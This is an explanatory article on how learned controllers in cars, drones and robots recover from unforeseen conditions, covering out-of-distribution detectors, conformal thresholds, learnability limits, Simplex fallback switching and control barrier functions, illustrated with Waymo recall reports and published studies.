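# Recovering safe behaviour after unforeseen conditions in learned control systems, and the limits of verifying it

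## What recovery from unforeseen conditions means

Recovery is action that returns a system from a dangerous but not yet harmful state to a safe one, as when a skidding car regains its grip or a drone that drops in a gust climbs back. Engineers who write every rule of the control software by hand can also list the problems they expect and write a response to each. But cars, drones, robots and aircraft increasingly run on software that learns its behaviour from data, and they can meet unforeseen conditions, which are situations that neither the training data nor the designers covered. It is hard to know whether a machine will recover from such a condition, and harder to check this in advance.

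### Controllers and training

A controller is the part of a machine that keeps its behaviour on target. It measures the current state, computes a correction, applies it through motors, brakes or valves, and measures again. IEEE's *Control Systems* describes this closed loop in devices from thermostats to spacecraft guidance computers. A cruise control set to 100 km/h that reads 96 opens the throttle a little, reads the speed again, and keeps repeating this while engaged. Because it acts on the difference between the actual and desired speed, it can hold the speed even when the car is heavier than usual or the road climbs. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion to a textbook on feedback, lists this tolerance of changed conditions among the main reasons for using feedback.

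In a learned controller, training produces some or all of the rule that turns measurements into commands. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes the most common method for robot arms. People demonstrate a task many times, and a training procedure adjusts the many numbers in a formula, called a neural network, until it maps camera images and other readings to roughly the commands the people gave. The other main method is trial and error, in which the software tries commands, each outcome receives a score, and the procedure keeps the changes that raise the score.

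Both recipes fit the formula to the examples or trials at hand and leave it almost unconstrained elsewhere. Two networks can have the same training score because they agree on every training image, yet give opposite steering commands for an image unlike any of them. A network also returns a command for any input, so without a separate check, a picture of a flooded road produces a steering angle just as a picture of a dry one does. Engineers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlikely under the process that produced the training data. Inside a control loop, errors can compound because a slightly wrong command takes the robot somewhere slightly unfamiliar, where the next command is likely to be worse. Agia counts these compounding errors among the problems that undermine learned controllers in use, and Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, still describe general-purpose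 robot controllers as "brittle during execution".

One experiment with a car suggests how large the effect can be. A learned controller named G-Maneuver performs the J-turn, in which a car reverses at speed, spins through half a turn and drives off forwards. Researchers study such manoeuvres as a last resort when braking can no longer prevent a crash. Its developers tuned G-Maneuver on dry asphalt from a single starting state, using a score based on final heading, collisions and jerkiness, but not road friction. Under those conditions it succeeded 90.11% of the time. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) reports that, in simulation, it completed the turn in 18.7% of 1,152 combinations of weather, starting state and other settings.

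That figure overstates the effect of unfamiliar conditions, because two of the six quantities they varied were the controller's own switching points (the reverse speed at which it begins to steer and the heading at which it steers back). Part of the loss therefore comes from detuning the controller. The result for the starting state is less confounded. No run passed in any weather when the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator had placed the car on the road, when the suspension was probably still settling.

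### Four kinds of trouble

Much of what goes wrong with an automated car is foreseen, and it helps to separate the foreseen kinds from the rest.

A component fault occurs when a part stops doing its job, such as when the wire to a wheel-speed sensor breaks and the controller reads zero from one wheel at motorway speed. Designers can work out how each part might fail and prescribe a response. The car standard ISO 26262 covers such faults in hardware and software. But a learned controller can fail even when every part works, for example on a surface that its tuning never included. In that case, as Chandra Shekar and colleagues put it, "nothing has malfunctioned", and a different standard, ISO 21448, applies.

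A rare but listed situation is one that the designers have described, however seldom a car meets it. One example is a school bus stopped with its red lights flashing. Traffic law prescribes the response, so NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, could open an investigation of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, after a media report of one incident. Waymo's cars had a behaviour for school buses, and features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the movements of other road users. After that release, some cars that had stopped for a bus computed that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo gave this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), and reported 12 citations and no collisions.

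Listing a situation evidently does not ensure that the system will handle it correctly. In November 2026 NHTSA was asking whether Waymo's remedy had worked, since most of the violations under review came after the company said it had deployed it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The regulator could still count the violations because it was clear what the car should have done.

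Some situations lie outside the operational design domain, the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds) in which a system is designed to work. The designers have considered these situations and decided that the car should not be in them. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that it began the same day to exclude times and places with a raised risk of floods on faster roads, using weather controls and changes to the cars' maps. A company can therefore change the domain quickly to limit where it sends its cars, but a road that was dry when a car set out can still flood before the car reaches it.

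Two collisions in Phoenix in December 2023 probably involved an unforeseen condition. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car wrongly predicted the pickup's motion and struck it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car struck the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo called such an encounter "exceptionally rare" in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) and an "unusual scenario" on its own site (Waymo, 2024). Neither account establishes whether anything similar had been in the training data or on an engineer's list, so calling the condition unforeseen is an inference. The inference is fair because Waymo soon afterwards changed the software in all 444 affected cars.

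With that update the crooked tow became a listed situation. The same happens to every unforeseen condition that anyone writes about, so a test built from published examples covers only conditions people now know. An unforeseen condition can also be a new combination of familiar things. The Straits Times reported that one of Waymo's November 2026 recalls followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer from view. A designer can list both traffic officers and blocked views and still miss the combination.

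### The recovery chain

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicted a crash, took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the desert. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with this incident because the same design can be used for learned controllers, with the network in place of the pilot. In this design, called runtime assurance, a monitor watches the machine in operation, and when the normal controller is about to cause harm, a simpler and better understood fallback replaces or corrects its commands.

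Recovery has four steps: detecting the danger, switching control, acting, and reaching a state from which normal operation can resume or in which the machine can safely stay. Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chance of recovery is the product of each step's chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded. If each of those chances were 95%, recovery would succeed about 81% of the time.

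Recovery most obviously fails when the system does not notice that something is wrong. Two cars hit the same pickup within minutes, which suggests that neither detected in time that the pickup was not following its predicted path. A monitor can also raise false alarms, and a taxi that brakes for every odd shadow is dangerous too. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a monitor that raised an alarm only when a robot's observations looked unfamiliar and its planned actions looked erratic at the same time. An alarm triggered by either sign alone would come sooner and miss fewer failures, but it would also produce many more false alarms. The monitor caught 91% of failures in the researchers' own trials, and its detection rate for kinds of failure they did not stage is unknown.

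A switch to the fallback can come too late, because the fallback works only while the machine is in its recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can still keep it within its safety limits. A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph has already left that set, although it hasn't hit anything yet. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026), the monitor for a walking humanoid robot gave an average of 0.58 seconds between a confident prediction of a fall and the torso's contact with the ground under the hardest pushes tested. The rest of the recovery has to fit into that time. Late noticing and late switching overlap in practice. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot whose internal record loses an obstacle that has gone out of sight. The robot chooses a path it predicts is clear, and by the time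 the obstacle reappears, the delay in execution has left too little distance to stop.

In the flooded-road case, the third link failed. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down but kept driving. Slowing is a sensible response to many hazards, but it was the wrong one here.

Recovery also depends on the end state, which is easy to overlook because it comes after the most dramatic part. In the J-turn tests, 20 runs completed the half turn, but the car was still spinning or sliding when control returned to normal driving. Chandra Shekar and colleagues rejected those runs, which lowered the accepted share from 18.7% to 16.9%. An automated car that cannot continue aims for a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, though stopping in a tunnel or on a level crossing is not safe. An aircraft in the air has no such state because it has to keep flying, and a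 humanoid has to keep balancing even to stand still.

### What anyone can check in advance

Hobbs and colleagues define verification as determining whether a system meets its requirements ("Did we build the system right?"). Validation is checking that a system which meets its requirements is also safe and fit for its real use ("Did we build the right system?"). The J-turn study gives an example of how a controller could meet a requirement and still be unfit to drive. The simulator's built-in score accepted any run that ended within 25 degrees of a half turn. By that requirement, the best settings were the fastest reverse speed with the latest counter-steer, with a 54.2% success rate. However, no run at those settings completed the turn while the controller was active. The typical car stopped turning at 158 degrees and coasted round the rest after hand-back.

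Unforeseen conditions cause a difficulty before verification can begin. Verification needs a requirement, and a requirement must describe the condition it applies to, but no description exists for an unforeseen condition. For the school bus, an engineer can require the vehicle to stay stationary while the red lights flash. In November 2023, an engineer could not have written such a requirement for the crooked tow, because nobody had yet described that condition.

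Some parts of the chain avoid this difficulty because their requirements refer to something inside the machine. One such requirement is that the fallback takes control within a tenth of a second of an alarm. Engineers can trigger the alarm at any speed and in any phase of operation and time the handover, without knowing what will set off the alarm in real use. They can also check that the fallback's commands stay within what the brakes and steering can deliver. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this work does not get harder as the normal controller grows more complex, and that nobody has to repeat it when the normal controller changes.

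No existing check confirms that a monitor will raise the alarm in every dangerous situation that nobody foresaw. Each test uses a situation that somebody thought of, and a pass shows only that the monitor handles that situation and perhaps others like it. Even a long run of passes provides only statistical evidence, which is weak for rare events.

The F-16's system did not need to recognise an unconscious pilot. It compared where the aircraft was going with where the ground was, so a single requirement to stay clear of the ground covered fainting, distraction and causes that nobody had written down. Much of runtime assurance consists of working out this idea. But the comparison relies on correct measurements and on a model of how the aircraft will respond to the pull-up, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that when the real system departs significantly from its model, guarantees derived from the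 model are invalid. Ice on the wings could cause such a departure. In Phoenix, a monitor that took its forecast of the pickup's path from the car's own prediction software could have computed a clear road. Engineers can build a margin of uncertainty into the model, and the guarantee then holds for every surprise within that margin, including those nobody has named, but they have to choose the margin in advance.

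## Detecting that a situation lies outside training

Engineers can build a detector that measures how much the current camera image or sensor reading differs from the training data, without having to foresee the cause, such as a flood. The detector gives each input a score, which is higher for inputs that differ more, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Designs differ mainly in how they compute the score.

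### What the detectors compute

The most direct score is the average distance from the new input to the closest few training examples. A density score estimates how thickly the training examples cluster around the new input. Both become impractical for camera images, because the detector must either store the whole training set on board or estimate a density over many thousands of pixel values. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, instead trained a neural network to turn every training image into a short list of numbers close to one fixed point. The score of a new image is the squared distance between the network's output and that point, which took about 2.2 milliseconds to compute.

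Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a short code and the other rebuilds the image from that code. After training on ordinary images, the pair usually rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image can serve as the score. Autoencoders have trouble with fine detail, however. In one of Cai and Koutsoukos's simulated drives, the score rose in ordinary conditions because the autoencoder could not redraw a speed-limit sign. Prediction error works similarly, except that a network forecasts the next reading and the score is the gap between the forecast and the actual reading.

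Another score comes from an ensemble, a set of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points and often from different random samples of the data. The score is how much their answers differ. The networks give similar answers where training data are plentiful, but their answers tend to spread out elsewhere because the data hardly constrain them. The method fails when all the networks make the same mistake, which can happen because they share a design and most of their data.

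### An early driving test

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) used an ensemble of networks to detect unfamiliar scenes and choose a safer path through them. Each network estimated how likely an expert driver would be to follow a proposed path in the current scene. The novelty score was the variance of the logarithms of these estimates across the ensemble.

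Robust imitative planning also used the disagreement between networks to pick the path. Suppose three networks rate path A at 9, 9 and 1 out of 10, and path B at 6, 6 and 5. A planner that compares the highest ratings picks A. The worst-case version of the method compares the lowest ratings, 1 for A and 5 for B, and picks B. Another version compares averages and would pick A.

The researchers also built a benchmark, CARNOVEL, because the existing challenge in the driving simulator CARLA let developers train on the scenarios they would be tested on. In CARNOVEL, the controllers learned from demonstrations in one simulated town, then drove through hills, roundabouts and turns that were not right angles, none of which the town contained. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination without an accident or traffic violation.

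| Planner | Unusual turns (70 runs) | Hills (40 runs) | Roundabouts (50 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, worst case | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% |
| Ensemble, average | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
| Ensemble, most favourable network | 68.6% | 75.0% | 6.0% |
| Single network | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% |

The roundabout results are the most informative, because the standard errors on the unusual turns reach 14 percentage points and the differences there could be chance. In roundabouts, the same kind of ensemble succeeded seven times as often when the planner used its most pessimistic member as when it used its most optimistic one. Caution evidently helped, but the car still failed in more than half of the roundabouts.

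To test detection, Filos and colleagues collected 50 crash scenes for each method and looked at the score four seconds before impact. The ensemble's variance gave a useful warning, but the single network's estimate of how likely its path was did not. In another variant, an expert provided a demonstration whenever the variance passed a threshold, and the controller learned from it immediately. Success rates rose with the number of demonstrations, although the researchers warned that such a controller can forget what it learned earlier.

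CARNOVEL's roads were missing from the training data, but the researchers chose them, so the benchmark covers untrained conditions and not strictly unforeseen ones. Later work also deals with robot controllers for which disagreement is a poor signal. Agia points out that a generative controller, which picks its action at random from several reasonable options, can change its commands sharply from one moment to the next. Other designs prepare the response before any alarm. Fallback-safe model predictive control, for example, keeps a backup plan available.

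### Setting the threshold

A detector needs a threshold score above which it raises an alarm, and conformal calibration is a common way to choose one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the rule. Engineers collect *n* fresh examples of ordinary operation, compute their scores and choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α. They then sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.

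With 999 examples and a rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th score. An ordinary new input's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking and sets off the alarm only if it is in the top ten, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 1%. This bound holds whatever the shape of the data. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) traces it to the even spread of ranks, which follows from exchangeability, the condition that every ordering of the old and new examples is equally probable.

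The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. For one particular set of 1,000 examples and a target of 10%, the actual false-alarm rate typically lies between 8% and 12%. More importantly, the guarantee covers only false alarms, not detection. A detector that ignored the camera and assigned scores at random would satisfy it, but with a target of 1% it would catch only 1% of floods.

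A new kind of condition breaks exchangeability. If every calibration image shows a dry road, an image of a flooded road was not equally likely to appear at any position in the collection. The alarm relies on this break to detect the new condition, but no theorem establishes how often the break will produce a high score. Milder changes also void the false-alarm guarantee, for example when engineers calibrate in the morning and the car drives in the afternoon.

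One correction for some shifts weights each calibration example by the ratio of the new probability density to the old one at that input, so that examples more likely under the new conditions count more. But nobody knows the new density for an unforeseen condition, and if the old data contain nothing like the new input, there are no similar examples to give more weight to.

### Combining evidence over time

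Ordinary driving produces an occasional odd frame, so a long run of odd frames is much stronger evidence of trouble than a single one. To measure this, Cai and Koutsoukos first converted each score into a p-value, the share of calibration scores at least as high. A p-value of 0.02 means 2% of the calibration images were at least as strange. Ordinary inputs give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while strange ones give values near 0.

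The detector then multiplies the evidence together. Each p-value *p* contributes a factor ε·*p*^(ε−1), where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5 the factor is 0.5/√*p*, which equals 5 for a p-value of 0.01 and 0.5 for a p-value of 1. The average factor is exactly 1 when the p-values are evenly spread and independent, so on average the product does not grow. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, and it resembles a gambler's fortune in a fair game. Ten p-values of 0.01 in a row multiply it to almost ten million. Because nobody knows the best ε beforehand, the researchers averaged the product over all values from 0 to 1:

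M = ∫₀¹ ∏ᵢ ε·*p*ᵢ^(ε−1) dε

In the autoencoder version, a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) rule turns M into an alarm. At every frame the detector adds the logarithm of M to a running total, subtracts a fixed allowance, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. The alarm sounds when the total passes a limit. With one setting, an allowance of 6 and a limit of 156, if the logarithm jumped to 20 and stayed there, the total would grow by 14 per frame and pass the limit on the twelfth frame.

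Independence is the assumption least likely to hold here, since consecutive video frames are nearly identical. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that a martingale over a whole video would keep growing even in ordinary driving. With the autoencoder, they therefore generated several random variations of each frame and multiplied their p-values, and with the distance score they used only the most recent frames. The p-values also depend on each other because they share a calibration set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that if the calibration scores happen to be low, the p-values of all later inputs tend to be too small, and multiplying them compounds the error. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the final alarm's false-alarm rate, which is supported only by tests.

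The tests used a simulated emergency-braking system, with a network that estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images. During training, the simulator's rain setting stayed between 0 and 20, and the network's average error was about half a metre. In one drive with heavier rain, the error reached almost 11 metres and the car crashed. The researchers ran 200 drives, 92 of which went beyond the trained range of rain. Across all the reported settings, the detectors caught all 92 and gave at most two false alarms in the other 108.

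The average delay was 12 to 21 frames, or 0.6 to 1 second, in which a car at 90 km/h travels 15 to 26 metres. The researchers appear to have tuned the alarm limits on the same drives that they report, which would make the results look better than they should. With 20 variations per frame, the autoencoder was too slow to use, because it needed about 75 milliseconds per frame and a new frame arrived every 50 milliseconds.

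### Rare events and false alarms

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when unforeseen conditions are rare. Suppose one decision in 100,000 is made in an unforeseen condition, and the detector catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of ordinary decisions. In 100,000 decisions it gives on average 0.95 genuine alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand is genuine. A car that makes ten decisions a second would make 100,000 in under three hours, with a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

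Better detection would hardly change this, because catching every unforeseen condition would raise the number of genuine alarms only from 0.95 to 1. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) notes that a conformal p-value can never be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1), so calibrating such a rare alarm on single inputs takes at least 105,000 ordinary examples.

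Combining frames helps because an unforeseen condition usually lasts longer than a chance oddity. But there is little evidence for very low false-alarm rates. If the 108 ordinary drives in the braking test each lasted about seven seconds, like the one Cai and Koutsoukos describe, they total less than 13 minutes of driving.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system responds. A car can ease off the accelerator often without much harm, but making an emergency stop every few minutes on a motorway would be dangerous.

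### Novelty and danger

Many unfamiliar inputs are harmless. Cai and Koutsoukos also tested a self-driving controller on 105 simulated drives with black lines painted on the road to mislead it. Their detector raised an alarm in all 105, but the car crashed in only 69, although the lines were just as new in the other 36. The researchers did not resolve how to tell the drives that ended in a crash from those that did not using the images alone.

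The opposite error, missing a real hazard, is worse. The rain in the braking test was only a visual effect and left the car's grip unchanged. On black ice, the tyres have almost no grip, but the road can look like damp asphalt, which the training images may cover well. A detector that scores only camera images then has little evidence of the danger.

One remedy is to weight unusual parts of the input by how much they affect the controller. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, multiplied the reconstruction error by a map of how strongly each part of the image affected the network's output. An unusual cloud then adds little to the total if it barely affects the output. But the map comes from the same network that is being monitored, so if a hazard wrongly has little effect on that network's output, the detector will tend to miss it.

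New objects can also be harder to detect than heavy rain. In another of Koutsoukos's tests, the detector learned from airport images of aircraft and ground vehicles, and people were the unknown class. Its area under the ROC curve was about 0.85, which would be poor for spotting people on an airfield. At that level, a randomly chosen unknown image scores higher than a randomly chosen known one about 85% of the time.

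### Predicting failure instead

Other monitors estimate whether the machine is about to fail, however familiar the scene looks. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) calibrated the alarm on examples of danger instead of ordinary operation, setting the threshold to limit missed alarms. In a driver-warning system, for example, the score could be the predicted distance to the nearest car. With 19 dangerous examples, engineers can set the alarm to sound at any predicted distance up to the largest in that set. A twentieth dangerous case drawn in the same way then has at most a 5% chance of being missed, because its predicted distance would have to exceed all the others. In many of the team's tests, fewer than 1% of safe situations set off an alarm.

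However, the new danger must now be exchangeable with the recorded dangers, and an unforeseen danger isn't. Luo and colleagues also warn that misses can be correlated, which matters little to a driver who may face one collision in a lifetime but a good deal to a fleet operator. They found little correlation in two sets of real driving data, but the two Waymo cars that hit the same pickup within minutes of each other illustrate how a weakness shared across a fleet could cause correlated misses.

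*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies a related guarantee to whole runs of a robot. People mark the states in which a run went wrong, and the robot warns when its current state comes close enough to one of them. If the controller fails in 20% of runs and the engineers allow the monitor to miss 10% of failures, the bound on failures without a warning is 2% of all runs. Allowing fewer misses causes more false alarms. Unlike a novelty score, which can miss failures in familiar states, this detector misses wholly new kinds of failure because they lie far from every recorded one.

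Agia's monitor, Sentinel, doesn't need recorded failures, because engineers build it from successful runs and a description of the task. It checks whether the robot's successive plans are consistent with each other, comparing the whole range of actions the controller might choose so that harmless switches between good options don't count as inconsistency. Because a robot can consistently follow a useless plan, Sentinel also uses a separate video question-answering model to check whether the robot is making progress. But that model is also learned and may itself encounter unfamiliar scenes, and a lack of progress may become visible only after the robot has lost time.

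*SAFECAST* (2026) is designed to keep failure detection reliable when conditions shift, for controllers that turn images and spoken or written instructions into robot actions. It builds on detectors that read the controller's internal signals and uses deliberately altered scenes in training and calibration. ReAP (2026) learns from successful and failed runs what failure looks like, then forecasts where a proposed action will lead and estimates the risk before the robot moves. Liu and colleagues, who developed it, report a good balance between accuracy and early warning in simulation and on real robots. However, an unforeseen condition may cause errors in ReAP's predictor as well as in the controller, making the forecast unreliable.

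### When detection can be learned at all

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any training procedure could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. Each case they considered pairs a distribution of familiar inputs with a distribution of unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable for a collection of cases if a single procedure works for every case in it, meaning that the procedure's expected error approaches the lowest error any available decision rule could reach as the number of familiar examples grows.

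If a share π of inputs is unfamiliar, the error of a rule *h* is

R(*h*) = (1 − π)·R_in(*h*) + π·R_out(*h*)

where R_in is its error on familiar inputs and R_out its error on unfamiliar ones. Since π is unknown, learning can succeed only if the lowest achievable total error equals the same weighted sum of the lowest achievable R_in and the lowest achievable R_out, for every π. Fang and colleagues call this the linear condition. It fails when the same image can occur in both groups. A rule that accepts everything makes no error on familiar inputs and a rule that rejects everything makes none on unfamiliar ones, but no rule can do both with an image that belongs to both. For the collection of all possible cases, detection is therefore not learnable whenever there is more than one rule to choose from.

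Keeping the two groups apart doesn't cure the problem. Detection remains unlearnable over all non-overlapping cases under three conditions:

- the set of rules has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility;
- for every input, at least one rule would flag it;
- the number of inputs that a rule may accept has no upper limit.

Neural networks generally meet the requirement of finite VC dimension, but any finite sample leaves gaps between the examples. A gap may contain familiar kinds of input that have not appeared yet, or unfamiliar ones, and we cannot tell which from the sample.

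For detectors built on standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues proved that detection over all non-overlapping cases is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only a finite number of images, but no training set comes close to covering them, and the theorem applies only as the data grow without limit. A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar impossibility results for the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so choosing a better threshold would not help.

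The positive results need further assumptions. If there are only finitely many possible distributions of familiar data, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, one rule can come arbitrarily close to the lowest error on both the familiar data and every unfamiliar distribution paired with it. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) allowed the number of examples needed to vary from case to case. Even then, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs did not guarantee learnability, which disproved a conjecture by Fang's team. Detection did become learnable when a gap of at least some known width separated the two groups, or when the groups did not overlap and the distribution of one of them had a smooth probability density. With a known gap, the paper's procedure amounts to accepting any input within that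 distance of a training example and rejecting the rest, which is the simple distance score again.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data and benchmarks happen to have helpful properties, such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Familiar examples alone can't confirm that this gap exists, because it depends on inputs nobody has collected. The braking test had no gap because the rain increased gradually past the trained limit, and the detectors took up to a second to respond. The crookedly towed pickup in Phoenix differed from an ordinary tow mainly in its angle and position, and whether that counts as a gap depends on how the detector measures distance.

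## Switching to a trusted backup controller in time

A prompt alarm helps only if something safer can take over. The Simplex architecture is the form of runtime assurance in which the monitor switches completely from an unverified main controller to a verified fallback, early enough for the fallback to succeed.

### How a Simplex design works

At every step, the main controller proposes a command, such as a steering angle and a throttle setting. The fallback computes its own command, which may be as simple as full braking. The monitor predicts the state the proposed command would lead to and checks whether the fallback could keep the vehicle safe from there. If it could, the proposed command goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the fallback's command goes to the brakes and steering.

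Engineers have to verify the fallback, the monitor and the switch, but not the main controller, because the design accounts for any command that controller might output. ASTM F3269, a standard for drones, builds on this design.

Designers must also decide when to return control to the main controller. If it takes over again as soon as the danger has passed, the machine may switch rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out its actuators and jolts its passengers. A latched design keeps the fallback in control until a release condition holds, such as a clear path ahead or a person's approval. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller could do the whole job, because the extra parts cost money, can themselves fail and give an attacker more to attack.

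### Why the switch has to come early

A car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its fallback is full braking, which slows it by 6 m/s every second after a half-second delay. The car covers 7.5 m during the delay and another 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 m while braking, so it needs 26.25 m to stop. The table lists three sets of states, each contained in the one above it.

| Set | States it contains | Distance to the obstacle at 15 m/s |
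|---|---|---|
| Safe set | The car has not hit the obstacle | More than 0 m |
| Recoverable set | Full braking would still prevent a collision | More than 26.25 m |
| Trigger set | The monitor leaves the main controller in charge | More than 28.7 m |

A monitor that started braking only at the edge of the safe set would do so at the moment of impact. Starting at the edge of the recoverable set would also be slightly too late, because the monitor checks only at intervals. Suppose it checks every tenth of a second, and the main controller might accelerate at 3 m/s² between checks. The car could then travel 1.5 m before the next check and need 27.2 m to stop from its new speed, for the total of 28.7 m in the table.

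On unexpected ice, the same car can brake at only 2 m/s². It needs 7.5 m for the delay and 56.25 m to brake, or 63.75 m in all. The arithmetic in the monitor's certificate (the calculation that shows a state to be recoverable) is correct, but it assumes a dry road. If the obstacle is 30 m away, the car therefore still counts as recoverable, and the monitor leaves the main controller in charge. If the car can only brake, it is already certain to hit the obstacle, at about 11.6 m/s even if the fallback takes over at once.

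### Computing the recoverable set

A single formula gives the recoverable set for a car braking in a straight line. For most machines, engineers need reachability analysis, which computes the states a machine can reach from a given starting point, or the starting points from which it can reach a given state.

Engineers can compute the full set of states from which the backup controller can recover in advance and store it, so that the monitor only has to look up the current state. But the computation grows steeply with the number of variables that describe the machine. The simplifications that keep it manageable can make the computed set much smaller than the true one, and the backup then takes over when it doesn't need to.

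The alternative is to simulate the fallback during operation. The monitor starts from the predicted next state and computes the path that the machine would follow under the fallback. It accepts the main controller's command if the whole path stays in the safe set and ends in a state the machine can maintain indefinitely, such as a car standing still, an aeroplane flying a holding circle or a spacecraft in a stable orbit. Small errors in the measurements and the model have a larger effect on longer simulated paths. However, this method is easy to update. If the car detects ice on the road, the monitor only has to lower the braking deceleration in its simulation from 6 m/s² to 2 m/s².

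An unverified program, even a learned one, can propose the fallback paths because the monitor checks each path before relying on it. If the program fails to find a new path, the machine follows the last one that passed the check. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the guarantee still holds, but then depends entirely on the simulation and on the states at the end of the path.

A single simulated path is accurate only if the model is exactly right. To allow for uncertainty, engineers set bounds on disturbances such as gusts, and the monitor computes a region that contains every state the machine could reach if the disturbances stay within those bounds. The fallback takes over if any part of the region is unsafe.

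Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022), in *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*, combined this kind of reachability calculation with theorem proving for a simulated racing car steered by a neural network. They did most of the theorem proving in advance, which produced a formula that the monitor could check quickly in each control cycle. As long as the formula held, the car could still reach its next waypoint within the desired range of speeds. The reachability calculation covered only a short time ahead, but it included the track's edges and obstacles.

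When only the waypoint check failed, the network kept control, because small deviations were common and often corrected themselves. When the reachable region touched an obstacle or the edge of the track, a fallback steered towards a stored state that had passed both checks. Lin and colleagues report that this kept the car safe in the simulator with few interventions. Their guarantee assumes that the model of the car is accurate to within a set tolerance.

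### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Simplex switching is abrupt, since the car drives normally until it brakes with full force. A control barrier function instead lets the monitor change the main controller's command just enough to keep the machine safe. The function gives each state *x* a score *h*(*x*), which is positive inside the recoverable set, zero on its edge and negative outside it.

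Suppose the state changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *f* describes how the machine moves without any command and *g* describes the effect of the command *u*. A command is acceptable if

∇*h*(*x*) · [*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*] + α(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which the score changes. The engineers choose α, an increasing function that equals zero when the score is zero. The inequality allows the score to fall quickly deep inside the set but only slowly near the edge. On the edge the score cannot fall at all, so the machine never leaves the set.

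Many commands may satisfy the inequality, and the filter picks the one closest to the main controller's proposal *u*_des:

*u*_act = argmin ‖*u* − *u*_des‖²

where the minimum is over all commands that satisfy the inequality and that the actuators can deliver. If the proposal is already acceptable, it goes through unchanged.

Ignoring the delay, a suitable score for the car on a dry road is *h* = 12*d* − *v*², where *d* is the distance to the obstacle in metres and *v* is the speed in metres per second. With α(*h*) = *h*, the inequality reduces to *u* ≤ *h*/(2*v*) − 6, where *u* is the acceleration. At 15 m/s and 40 m from the obstacle, the car may accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s². At 30 m, it must brake at 1.5 m/s² or more. At 18.75 m, the score is zero and the car must brake at the full 6 m/s². With a different α, the car would start braking earlier and more gently, or later and more sharply.

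Finding *h* is the hard part. The distance alone would not work as *h*, because the brakes change the speed immediately but the distance only afterwards, so the command would not appear in the inequality. Engineers also have to show that an acceptable command exists at every point in the set, given the limits of the brakes and motors. They can do this well for simple machines. Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a laboratory where outside users upload programs that drive a swarm of small wheeled robots. The operators don't inspect the programs for safety, because a control barrier function corrects any command that would make two robots collide.

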